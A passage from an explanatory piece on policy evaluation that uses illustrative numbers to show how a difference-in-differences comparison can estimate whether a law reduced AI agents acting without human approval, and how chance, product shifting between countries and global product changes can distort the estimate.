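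| Agents that act without approval | 100 | 60 | 80 | 52 |

A minister in the regulated country could announce that the law had reduced the number of agents acting without approval by 40%. But investors had cut their spending in both countries, and releases of all kinds fell by 35% in each. Agents that act without approval also fell by 35% in the country with no law. The same fall in the regulated country would have left 65 of them, so the estimated effect of the law is

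60 − 100 × (52 ÷ 80) = −5

The law therefore accounts for five of the 40 missing agents, and the slowdown accounts for the other 35. Consistent with this, agents that act without approval fell from 50% to 46% of releases in the regulated market and stayed at 50% in the other.

Even the apparent reduction of five agents may be due to chance, since a count of about 65 typically varies randomly by around eight (√65) from year to year. The estimate also depends on whether the analyst assumes that, without the law, both markets would have lost the same percentage of agents or the same number. Assuming the same number raises the expected figure to 72 and the law's apparent effect to 12. Analysts should therefore choose their method before they see the results, and use several years of data to check that the two markets were following similar trends before the law.

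Companies that move their products would distort the comparison. Suppose the five missing agents went on sale in the unregulated country instead, raising its total from 52 to 57. The formula would then give an effect of about −11, more than twice as large as before, even though the law had not changed the total number of such agents in the two countries combined.

The opposite mistake can occur if companies sell the same product everywhere. Suppose they respond to the law by adding approval steps in both countries, and the unregulated total falls to 48. The formula now gives zero, so the law appears to have had no effect even though it changed products in both countries.

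That second mistake is a serious risk with frontier developers, because a few companies sell similar products around the world. Comparing products from the same company may work better. If a law covers agents that make payments but not agents that do research, a regulator can check whether approval steps become more common in the first group than in the second. This would also remove much of the effect of a general slowdown, as long as investors didn't abandon one kind of agent faster than the other.

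All of these comparisons need figures from before the law. New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier developers don't limit agency, but companies may become more cautious once the laws take effect in January. Nobody will be able to tell how much more cautious unless someone records this month how often agents act without approval.
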